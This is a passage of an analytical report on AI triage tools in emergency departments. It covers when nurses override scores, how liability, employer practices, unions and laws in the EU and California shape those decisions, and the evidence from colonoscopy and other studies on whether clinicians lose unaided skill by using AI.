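Even with no override cost, the nurse should be much surer before she lowers a level than before she raises one. An equal cost in both directions adds the same amount to how sure she must be for each, but the threshold for lowering starts higher, so it reaches 100 percent first. At a cost of 10, a nurse who is 50 percent sure will still raise a level, but one who is 95 percent sure won't lower one. A screen that makes raising and lowering equally hard can therefore stop nurses from lowering levels while they continue to raise them.

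Letting nurses raise a level without giving a reason is the easier half of the rule to defend. It would bring the threshold back from 0.30 to 0.20 in this example, and nurses would move up more patients with uncertain but dangerous signs. It would also increase over-triage, since a nurse who acts on a 20 percent chance will usually be wrong.

It is harder to judge whether nurses should still have to record a reason when they lower a triage level, because many of these overrides are right, as most of those in Taiwan seem to have been. The nurses there had to record a reason each time and still lowered levels, but nobody knows how many more they would have lowered without the requirement.

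The effect of lowering too few levels can add up. If the gap between the study nurses and the duty nurses in the eTRIAGE study held for all of that hospital's 67,000 annual visits, about ten patients a day would keep a level that a study nurse would have lowered. Some would belong at that level. The rest would be ahead of sicker people in the queue, and no record would link those people's longer wait to the override screen.

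Southern Health also lets nurses raise a computed level further than they can lower it. When a patient's pain rating doesn't match how the patient looks, the nurse may lower the level by only one step, for example from 2 to 3. If she suspects a threat to life or limb, she may raise it as far as she thinks appropriate, for example from 4 to 2. She has to document her assessment and her reason for the change. The one-step limit prevents the most dangerous kind of mistake, in which one nurse's doubt about a patient's pain sends someone from near the front of the queue to the back. It also guarantees some over-triage. If the program puts a man at level 2 because he rates his stomach pain at ten, the nurse can move him no lower than level 3, even if he is chatting on the phone and she is sure he belongs at level 4.

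A hospital could also require more explanation for overrides that could do more harm if wrong. Nurses could move any patient to a more urgent level immediately and add the reason later, and move a patient from level 4 to level 5 without giving one. They would have to give a reason first only when moving a patient out of level 1 or 2. To test whether this works better than a uniform rule, the hospital could randomly assign shifts to one rule or the other and compare outcomes for all patients, including those whose levels nobody changed.

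## How employers, liability and law shape the decision to override

When a nurse overrides a triage score, she leaves a record of the disagreement under her name. Suppose the software recommends level 3 for a 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain, the nurse accepts it, and the woman collapses in the waiting room. The record shows that the nurse's decision matched the recommendation. If the software had recommended level 2 and the nurse had changed it to the less urgent level 3, the record would show that she overrode a warning. That record is much harder to defend, even if she examined the woman just as carefully.

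A department that judges its triage nurses by how often they agree with the software counts every override as a mistake, including those that helped the patient. A nurse who knows this may record the recommended triage level even when she thinks a different one is more likely to be right.

### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute that began with an alert rather than a triage score. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. Following hospital protocol, the charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start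 intravenous fluids.

When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so he warned that the extra fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The charge nurse told Hart to give fluids because the protocol called for them after a sepsis alert. The software itself had no authority over him. Hart could refuse to give them, but he could not prescribe an alternative, so his refusal alone would have left the woman's blood pressure untreated. The dispute ended when it did because a prescriber happened to be within earshot.

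This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done to this woman. The alert may have been right about sepsis, and she clearly needed urgent attention. Hart's objection was to the standard treatment.

A triage nurse has one advantage over Hart, because she can usually change the triage level herself. But she may have to argue with a senior colleague who trusts the score, and her evidence may be less obvious than a catheter.

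Hospital policy can also require nurses to act on software output while leaving the final decision to them. An intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California told Scientific American that bedside staff must evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although he estimates that about half are false. Kaiser says its care teams make the decisions and it tests and monitors the tools rigorously. Both accounts can be true, because a nurse may be free to reject each alert and still have to leave a sicker patient to check it.

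### What nurses say about overriding

The most direct figures come from an August 2026 Black Book Research poll of 202 nurses. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, only 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, and 57 percent had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Fifty-one percent said their employers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 56 percent said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

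These results suggest that fear of consequences is common, but they are imprecise. Even if the 202 nurses were a random sample, the 38 percent would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. TechTarget does not explain how Black Book chose the nurses or name an outside sponsor. The remaining 62 percent may include nurses who were unsure or had never tried to override anything. The survey also covered many kinds of hospital AI, including staffing and documentation tools, so it can't show how safe nurses feel when they change a triage level.

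In May 2024, National Nurses United, a large American nurses' union, published a survey of its members. Significant portions of respondents disagreed with AI-generated risk assessments and with AI-generated summaries for the next shift, according to *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The union campaigns against the way hospitals use AI, and its members may be more likely than other nurses to share its view. Disagreement with an assessment also doesn't show that the assessment was wrong or that the nurse felt unable to change it.

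In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) write that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. They cite the union's survey and the Scientific American article for this claim, so the report adds little independent evidence.

#### Triage nurses in Shanghai

Two studies from Shanghai focused on triage nurses. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026), Jiang, Kong and colleagues at Tongji University surveyed nurses at nine hospitals that were piloting the same AI triage system. The system recommended a triage level, which the nurse could accept or override. The researchers invited all 196 eligible nurses and analyzed 162 valid questionnaires.

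In one study, nurses had more favorable attitudes toward the system when they felt psychologically safe, meaning that they felt able to use, question, override or report concerns about its recommendations without blame or punishment. Attitude scores were 0.40 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in psychological safety, other things being equal. Nurses with favorable attitudes were also more likely to intend to keep using the system. This link seemed somewhat weaker among nurses who worried more about errors and liability, but chance could explain that result.

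The study measured nurses' intentions rather than actual overrides. Each nurse also answered every question at the same time, so one who liked her workplace might have rated everything highly. Still, the study gives hospitals a reason to make it safe for nurses to disagree if they want them to use a triage tool.

The survey also found essentially no difference in average psychological safety between the nine hospitals, though nurses' answers varied within each hospital. With so few hospitals, the survey could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that a nurse's immediate supervisor or her own temperament may matter more than hospital policy.

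The other study, *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, drew on interviews with 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals, ten of whom had used AI triage. These ten could change the AI's results, but no clear rule set the limits of that power. One nurse asked who would be responsible if she followed the system and a patient's treatment came too late. The paper suggests that junior nurses may follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses hesitate to change its results for fear of disputes. It quotes no senior nurse describing this hesitation, so the claim about senior nurses is better treated as the researchers' interpretation than as a finding. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, which may have made some of them reluctant to criticize their hospital.

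### Assurances and union contracts

Some employers have tried to remove the fear of overriding. When UMass Memorial introduced KATE, the health system's leaders worked with the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local union bargaining committee to reassure nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool, a manager told TechTarget.

The promise is clear, and the union's involvement probably made it more credible. But it could only cover UMass Memorial's own actions, such as disciplining a nurse. The hospital can't prevent a patient from suing her or a licensing board from investigating her. The manager also didn't say whether the promise extended to nurses who accept a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

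A union contract can make such promises enforceable. In October 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). The union, which represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there, says the agreement protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. How well it protects them depends on its wording, which Goldstein does not report. A nurse facing discipline could enforce a ban on using override counts in performance reviews, but a clause saying that AI will "support" clinical judgment would do little for her.

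Contracts can also give nurses a say before a hospital adopts a tool. At UC Davis Health, a union representative used a contract right to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in vital signs. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses were expected to respond. The meeting let nurses raise that question before anyone could blame them for being slow. The hospital went ahead with a pilot but dropped the sensor after about a year, saying the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

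### Liability for following and for overriding

A nurse can face blame whether she follows the software's recommendation or overrides it. In a negligence case, an American court generally asks whether she acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have in the same circumstances. The recommendation is one of those circumstances, but it isn't decisive.

The 66-year-old man with the leaking artery has normal vital signs but is sweating and can't keep still. If the nurse accepts a recommended level 4, his lawyer can argue that a careful nurse would have acted on what she saw. If the software had recommended level 2 and she had changed it to level 4, the lawyer could point to both the warning and her override. The patient would usually sue the hospital as well, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. The nurse may therefore worry more about her job and license than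 about paying damages.

A nurse may be more likely to be blamed for wrongly overriding the software than for wrongly accepting its recommendation. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her own triage level is right and a 40 percent chance that the software's is. Her hospital would blame her for 90 percent of wrong overrides but only 30 percent of wrong acceptances, because in those the software made the same mistake. If she overrides, her chance of being wrong and blamed is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percent. If she accepts, it is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. Accepting is safer for her, even though she thinks her own level is more likely to be right for the patient.

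More generally, let *a* be the chance that the nurse is blamed for a wrong override and *b* the chance that she is blamed for a wrong acceptance. Overriding is safer for her only when her confidence in the triage level she chose exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*).

| Chance of blame for a wrong override | Chance of blame for a wrong acceptance | Confidence above which overriding is safer for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
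| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% |

These figures are invented, and real nurses care about their patients as well as about blame. But the last row shows a problem with protecting only overrides. If a hospital blamed nurses for accepting wrong scores but never for overriding, a nurse who wanted to avoid blame would override at the slightest doubt. Protecting careful decisions, whether to accept or override, avoids pushing her either way.

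The risk of blame also depends on whether a nurse raises or lowers a patient's urgency level. Wrongly raising it makes other patients wait longer, but nobody is likely to trace that delay back to the nurse. Fear of blame should therefore mainly discourage nurses from lowering levels, as it may have done among the duty nurses in the eTRIAGE study.

#### Whether a hospital or vendor can blame the nurse

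A patient may also sue the company that made the software or the hospital that chose it. The company might argue that the real cause of the harm was the nurse's failure to override a wrong recommendation. Lawyers call this a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the injury. If a court accepts the argument, the company is not liable.

According to the text of *CA AB2575*, California already bars defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill, which did not become law, would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical decision support system from arguing that a health care worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. Defendants in California can still try this argument, but a court may well reject it. Courts are generally less willing to treat an event as superseding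 if it was foreseeable, and a company that sells a triage tool knows that nurses will sometimes follow its mistakes.

### The law in December 2026

#### The European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, and can disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027.

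The Act is unlikely to cover every program that computes a triage level. Its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies rules written by people, so the Act may not cover a program like eCTAS.

Article 14 would require that a nurse be able to override a score, but it doesn't prohibit her manager from criticizing her for it. Article 26 may help somewhat, since a nurse who needs approval for each override arguably lacks the authority the Act requires. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, an essay about AI that classifies bone marrow cells, Gitau (2026) writes that the Act leaves open how the clinician, the developer and the hospital share responsibility when a patient is harmed.

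#### The Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, not the nurses who use it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

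Triage fits this condition poorly. A nurse with three minutes per patient may have time to read a sentence about age and heart rate, but not to work out whether the software has weighed them properly. The FDA warned in its 2022 guidance that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026 with a generally more permissive version, but the condition in the 2016 law remains.

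FDA rules can affect how a company tests and explains its software, but they don't protect a nurse from her employer if she rejects the software's recommendation.

#### California

California came closest to giving nurses that protection. In 2026, the legislature passed two bills on clinicians' freedom to disagree with AI recommendations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one and vetoed the other on September 30.

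The bill he signed, AB 1979, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to take reasonable steps to preserve licensed clinicians' ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care (Sheppard, *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy*, 2026). The law covers AI recommendations that aid decisions about the timing of care, so it seems to cover acuity levels recommended by a trained model.

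The duty is broad, and its practical effect is uncertain. According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, neither the California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill, nor the bill's author gave an example of a current use of AI that it would prohibit. The state's hospital and medical associations took neutral positions, though the medical association had opposed earlier, broader versions. Regulators or courts will have to decide what "reasonable steps" means. The phrase might require only a line in a policy manual, or it might bar a hospital from ranking its nurses by how often they agree with the AI.

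The vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" either an override or reliance on the software, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Hospitals would also have had to tell workers that they could override an output when their professional judgment called for it (California State Assembly, *Assembly Third Reading*, 2026). A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's labor commissioner.

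In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority to override" without review or supervision. The coalition wrote that an employer could face liability if it responded to a harmful override with peer review or discipline. National Nurses United argued that the bill would protect nurses who rejected unsafe recommendations and prevent companies from using them as scapegoats.

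The hospitals had a real concern, since a manager should be able to act if a nurse lowers a patient from level 2 to level 4 without looking at him. But the word "solely" seems to allow that, because the manager could discipline the nurse for failing to examine the patient. The coalition's claim that employers would have had no way to address such harm therefore looks too strong.

The same word also made the bill hard to apply. Suppose a hospital says it disciplined a nurse for a poor assessment, and she says it disciplined her for the override that followed. To determine the hospital's motive, someone would have to decide whether her clinical judgment was reasonable. Newsom gave similar reasons for his veto, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise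 to judge clinical standards of care. He also praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

From July 1, 2027, another new law, SB 947, may provide some of the missing protection. It covers software that scores or classifies employees, and employers will not be able to discipline or dismiss someone on its output alone. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as supervisor reviews or work product. If a program flagged a nurse for low agreement with the triage tool, her manager would need other evidence to discipline or dismiss her. It is less clear whether the law would apply if the manager counted her overrides in a spreadsheet.

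### What a right to override achieves

Most triage nurses in the studies described so far could already override the score. The screens in Canada and Taiwan and the system in Shanghai all allowed it. For them, a legal right to override would mostly confirm that permission. It would not shorten the override steps, bring more nurses to a crowded desk or persuade a charge nurse who trusts the software.

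A right can still make a small difference. It could prevent a hospital from locking the triage level on the screen or requiring a supervisor's approval for every change. A nurse can also cite it in an argument. If Hart could have cited a rule allowing him to stop the fluids and call a physician immediately, he would not have needed a physician to overhear him.

A right to override can also make the nurse's position worse. The more firmly a hospital insists that she has the final say, the more easily it can blame her for a wrong triage level, even if the software suggested it and she had three minutes to decide. AB 2575 addressed this by combining the right to override with a ban on treating a failure to override as a superseding cause. California enacted the duty to preserve independent judgment without that ban. From January 2027, a hospital or vendor there could try to argue that a nurse's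 independence makes her responsible for following its software.

The right to override a score would be useful only if the hospital made it easier to exercise. The hospital could let an override take effect before anyone reviews it, and could name a physician on each shift to settle disagreements between a nurse and her supervisor. These measures would take staff time, which is scarce in the departments where nurses are most likely to accept a score they doubt.

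### Using override logs without punishing nurses

Employers can use a log of overrides to find faults in the software, but they can also use it to judge nurses. The log becomes less useful if nurses expect to be judged by it. According to TechTarget, a third of the nurses in the Black Book survey said they were less willing to report a near miss, and 49 percent used workarounds to reduce alerts. At triage, a nurse might stop overriding, or change a pain score until the program gives the level she wants. The log would then show fewer disagreements even though the software had not improved.

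Individual override rates are also too noisy for monthly comparisons. A nurse who sees 600 patients a month and changes 8.5 percent of scores, the rate in the large Canadian study, would average 51 overrides a month, but chance alone would often move the number between about 38 and 64. A manager might question her after a high month and praise her after a low one even though her work had not changed. Two equally good nurses may also have different rates because one works nights or sees more small children.

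Seven current and former nurses said managers at Kaiser routinely criticized telephone advice nurses or called them into performance meetings over calls longer than 15 minutes, according to The Markup's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026). One nurse, a union steward, said she had accompanied colleagues who were found to have done everything right except keep the call short. Kaiser says it does not use average call time to assess performance. A target for call length, like a target for override rates, could discourage a nurse from spending more time on an unusual patient.

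A hospital could reduce this danger by keeping two versions of each override record. The version in the patient's chart should include the nurse's name and reason, because the next clinician may have to ask her what she saw. The people who maintain the software need the complaint, the two triage levels, the reason and the patient's outcome, but rarely the nurse's name. Removing names would not guarantee anonymity in a small department, so the hospital would also need a rule against using this second version in performance reviews.

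The hospital would still need to identify careless nurses, which it could do by reviewing charts after serious harm or a complaint and by checking a random sample of both overrides and acceptances. Reviewers would judge overrides and acceptances by the same standard, which is whether the nurse examined the patient adequately and made a reasonable decision with what she knew. The hospital would discipline reckless conduct, such as lowering a triage level without seeing the patient, and respond to honest mistakes with advice or training. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar "just culture" approach, along with protection for nurses who follow hospital protocol in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. Their survey tested neither, so they present both as ideas for hospitals to evaluate.

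A hospital can't promise that override records will stay private. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps a hospital's analyses for a registered patient safety organization out of lawsuits. It doesn't protect the original medical record, so a patient's lawyer could still obtain the nurse's override and the reason given for it. Nurses should know this before they start writing in the log.

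Hospitals could also use the logs to check whether the software treats some patients worse than others. From January 1, 2027, another California law, SB 503, will require hospitals to monitor decision support systems for biased effects, according to Holland & Knight. If nurses at one hospital raised the software's levels for Black patients twice as often as for White patients with the same complaints, the software might be underrating the urgency of Black patients' conditions, or the nurses might be overrating it. The hospital would have to compare the patients' outcomes to find out. That comparison would need honest entries from many nurses, who are more likely to provide them if their managers can't use the logs to rank staff.

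## How unaided skill erodes

To catch a wrong score, a nurse has to be able to triage without one. That unaided skill may decline as she uses the software. Her department could miss the decline for years, because its records show only how she does with the software on. None of the triage studies cited here measured nurses' unaided skill before and after a tool was introduced. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy and from online experiments with fractions and reading, so it applies to triage only by analogy.

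### What the software does in the nurse's place

Triage draws on several abilities. A good nurse notices within seconds whether the 71-year-old woman with abdominal pain looks ill, then decides what to ask her, such as whether she has passed blood. The nurse also has to weigh signs that mean little until they are combined, like the back pain, sweating and restlessness of the man with the leaking artery. Each kind of tool does a different part of this work.

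| Ability | eCTAS and similar rule-based programs | TriageGO | KATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that a patient looks ill | Nurse | Nurse | Nurse |
| Choosing the next question | Program lists the modifiers for the complaint; nurse asks the rest | Nurse | Nurse, though the software may point to an illness in the record |
| Weighing the signs together | Fixed rules | Trained model, before the nurse records a level | Nurse first, then a trained model that mostly notifies her if it differs |

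A nurse who uses TriageGO gets less practice at weighing signs, and one who uses eCTAS gets less practice at remembering which signs matter for each complaint. KATE should interfere least with practice, because the nurse usually chooses a triage level herself first. But if she expects an alert whenever she is wrong, she may weigh the signs less carefully.

None of the tools in the table takes the patient's appearance as an input. Nurses could still lose some of their ability to notice signs such as gray skin if what they see stops affecting the triage level they record. Noticing these signs depends on habit as well as talent, and it is easy to lose a habit that never affects a decision.

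### Lost skill, missing skill and lapsed attention

Skills fade when people stop using them. A nurse who sees 40 patients in a shift used to judge all 40 herself. When the software recommends a triage level for every patient, she may judge only a few herself, mostly those whose scores look odd.

A nurse who relies on the software also learns less from her mistakes. If she triages a man alone, assigns him level 4 and later hears that he collapsed, she knows she misjudged him. If she accepted the software's level 4, she may not know what she would have chosen, so she learns more about the software than about her own judgment. Triage nurses already get little feedback of this kind.

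Attention can fall much faster than skill. A nurse who can still recognize a sick patient may look less carefully because she is used to having help.

These processes can produce the same test result. Suppose three nurses each choose the right triage level for 70 percent of patients on a day when the software is down.

- One nurse got 80 percent right before the software arrived, and after two weeks without it she still gets 70. She has lost a skill she once had, which is deskilling.
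- Another also used to get 80 percent right, and she is back at 80 by her third shift without the software. Her attention had lapsed.
- The last nurse learned triage with the software and has never done better than 70 percent alone, while nurses who trained without it reach 80. This is never-skilling, the failure of a novice to acquire a skill because the tool did the work.

A nurse who has lost her skill needs practice, an inattentive nurse may need only a warning that the software is off, and a nurse who never learned the skill needs teaching. The last problem, called never-skilling, is the hardest to detect because the nurse has no earlier, better results to compare with.

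Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds mis-skilling, in which clinicians learn the software's errors. If a program regularly underestimates the urgency of abdominal pain in older people, a new nurse might learn that such patients are usually triage level 3 and continue to believe this when working without the program. Greengrass's framework is theoretical, and he has not tested how often any of this happens.

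### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

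*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. As part of a separate trial, the AI was available on some days and not on others, so the same endoscopists kept doing some examinations without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in practice.

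The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 from roughly the three months before the centers introduced AI and 648 from the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The margin of error around this six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination made little difference.

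The endoscopists found the most dangerous growths about as often after as before, though the numbers are too small to be conclusive. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after, and the endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who regularly use AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when polyp-detection software was on. If that is the cause, the problem sounds more like lapsed attention than lost skill. An endoscopist with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like, especially while doing nearly half of her examinations without AI.

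#### Why three months before and after cannot settle the cause

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program during the study, on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers did not know why more than a third of all the patients had come for a colonoscopy, which limited how much adjusting for the reason could help.

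The endoscopists may also have hurried. Endoscopists inspect the bowel while withdrawing the instrument and can miss adenomas if they withdraw it too quickly. Budzyń and colleagues had no withdrawal times, so they could not check whether the busier centers were working faster.

Detection was also lower in the examinations with AI, which is another reason for doubt. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent when they worked unaided a few months earlier. A change in the patients or the pace of work could explain lower detection both with and without AI. But so could less attentive endoscopists, and the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 percent could be due to chance, so this comparison doesn't rule out deskilling.

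Detection rates fell most at two centers where they had started high, including one where the rate dropped 12 percentage points from 39.7 percent. Unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing has changed, a pattern called regression to the mean.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the patients examined without AI in the second period. She adds that detection was low throughout compared with the current American target of 35 percent, so the result may not apply to American endoscopists.

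A comparison with similar centers that had no AI during the same months would have resolved much of this uncertainty. If detection had also fallen by six points at those centers, the AI would be very unlikely to have caused the drop.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but interpret it as skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can rely on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort on constant watching and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure whether the endoscopists got better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems about right.

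### Studies that found no lasting loss

A larger Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023 at one hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. The analysis covered 4,712 examinations, half with AI and half without, by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers tracked adenoma detection with a running score that shows whether it is staying above or below a set standard. In examinations without AI, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent kept improving, and those who had started lower did not change significantly.

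*Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection*, a 2025 conference report by Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, gives detection rates of 40.5 percent with AI and 32.4 percent without it. The study made this comparison fairer with propensity score matching, which pairs patients who were about equally likely to be examined with AI, based on age, sex, reason for the examination and bowel cleanliness. Matching patients does much less to show whether the endoscopists lost skill. For that, the researchers would have needed similar endoscopists who spent the three years without AI. People may improve over three years for many reasons, and the improvement could hide a loss of skill.

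The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the study left out beginners and that the research team included developers of the AI. It also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, because all 19 were experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and the cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. However, the researchers did not randomize patients, so more people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI. The letter concerns performance with the AI on, but it is also relevant to measuring skill, because an overall detection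 rate can hold steady, or even rise, while people get worse at finding what matters most. In triage, a nurse's overall accuracy could likewise stay the same while she under-triaged more patients with rare, dangerous conditions.

#### Norway, before, during and after

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimeters. This measure doesn't need a laboratory result.

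| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists clearly found more with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's results before the AI and its results afterward.

This is some evidence against lasting deskilling, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error includes a drop from about 28 to 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced group would be expected to improve over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, so if they did not, the AI may have slowed their learning. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to tell.

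The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish endoscopists worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians worked without it after it had been withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and end once the AI is removed, which would fit a lapse in attention. If so, a triage department should worry more about a two-hour outage mid-shift, when nurses are still used to having a score, than about how they perform months after it cancels its AI contract.

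### Ten minutes of help with fractions

Randomized experiments can show cause more clearly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments of about 15 minutes each, with 1,222 participants in total. Participants solved fraction problems or answered questions about a text, either alone or with an AI assistant that gave the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

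| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI at any point | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had AI, so those left in the group that worked alone were probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing people before the AI appeared, and the difference shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

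In the second experiment, how people used the AI seemed to matter. Those who said they mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for hints may have been more eager to learn. The few who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89 percent, while the comparison group solved 77 percent. Neither group had AI help, so motivation must explain at least part of that gap.

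The experiments show that a short period of help can reduce what people do immediately afterwards, but not that anyone lost a skill. People in the comparison group had just practiced on a dozen or so similar fraction problems, which may explain some of their advantage. The people who got help may also have been less willing to make an effort after getting easy answers. Nobody retested the participants the next day.

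The results have limited implications for an experienced triage nurse. She has assessed thousands of patients, and ten minutes of help cannot remove that experience. She also cannot skip a patient, whereas the participants could skip any problem without penalty. The results are more relevant to a new nurse who is still learning, especially if she asks the software for the triage level before trying to work it out herself.

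### Can the software teach?

Triage software might also improve unaided skill. If KATE alerts a new nurse that her patient with a fever has sickle cell disease, she may remember the danger next time, even without KATE. A rule-based program shows her the modifiers for each complaint many times a day. Some triage nurses consider decision support useful for teaching novices, and they are well placed to notice when a new colleague is struggling. But a novice may look competent while using the program without having learned much, and a colleague watching her would have trouble noticing.

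The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists improved by almost eight points with AI, but after adjustment, most of that gain was no longer visible once the AI was removed. This is a reason for caution about research on other trainees, such as *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), which concerns AI-supported training for radiology residents. Better results with the AI on would show that it helped the residents, but only a later test without it could show that they had learned from it.

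People may learn more from a tool that makes them do some of the work. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized study in which practicing mathematics with GPT-4 made high school students perform worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. This suggests giving triage software a training mode that prompts new nurses to say what worries them about a patient, then comments on their answers.

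Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees first, because they benefit most. This makes sense if the aim is to find more polyps now, but trainees also have the most left to learn. The inexperienced endoscopists in their trial had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use AI from their first day.

### What nurses' unions say
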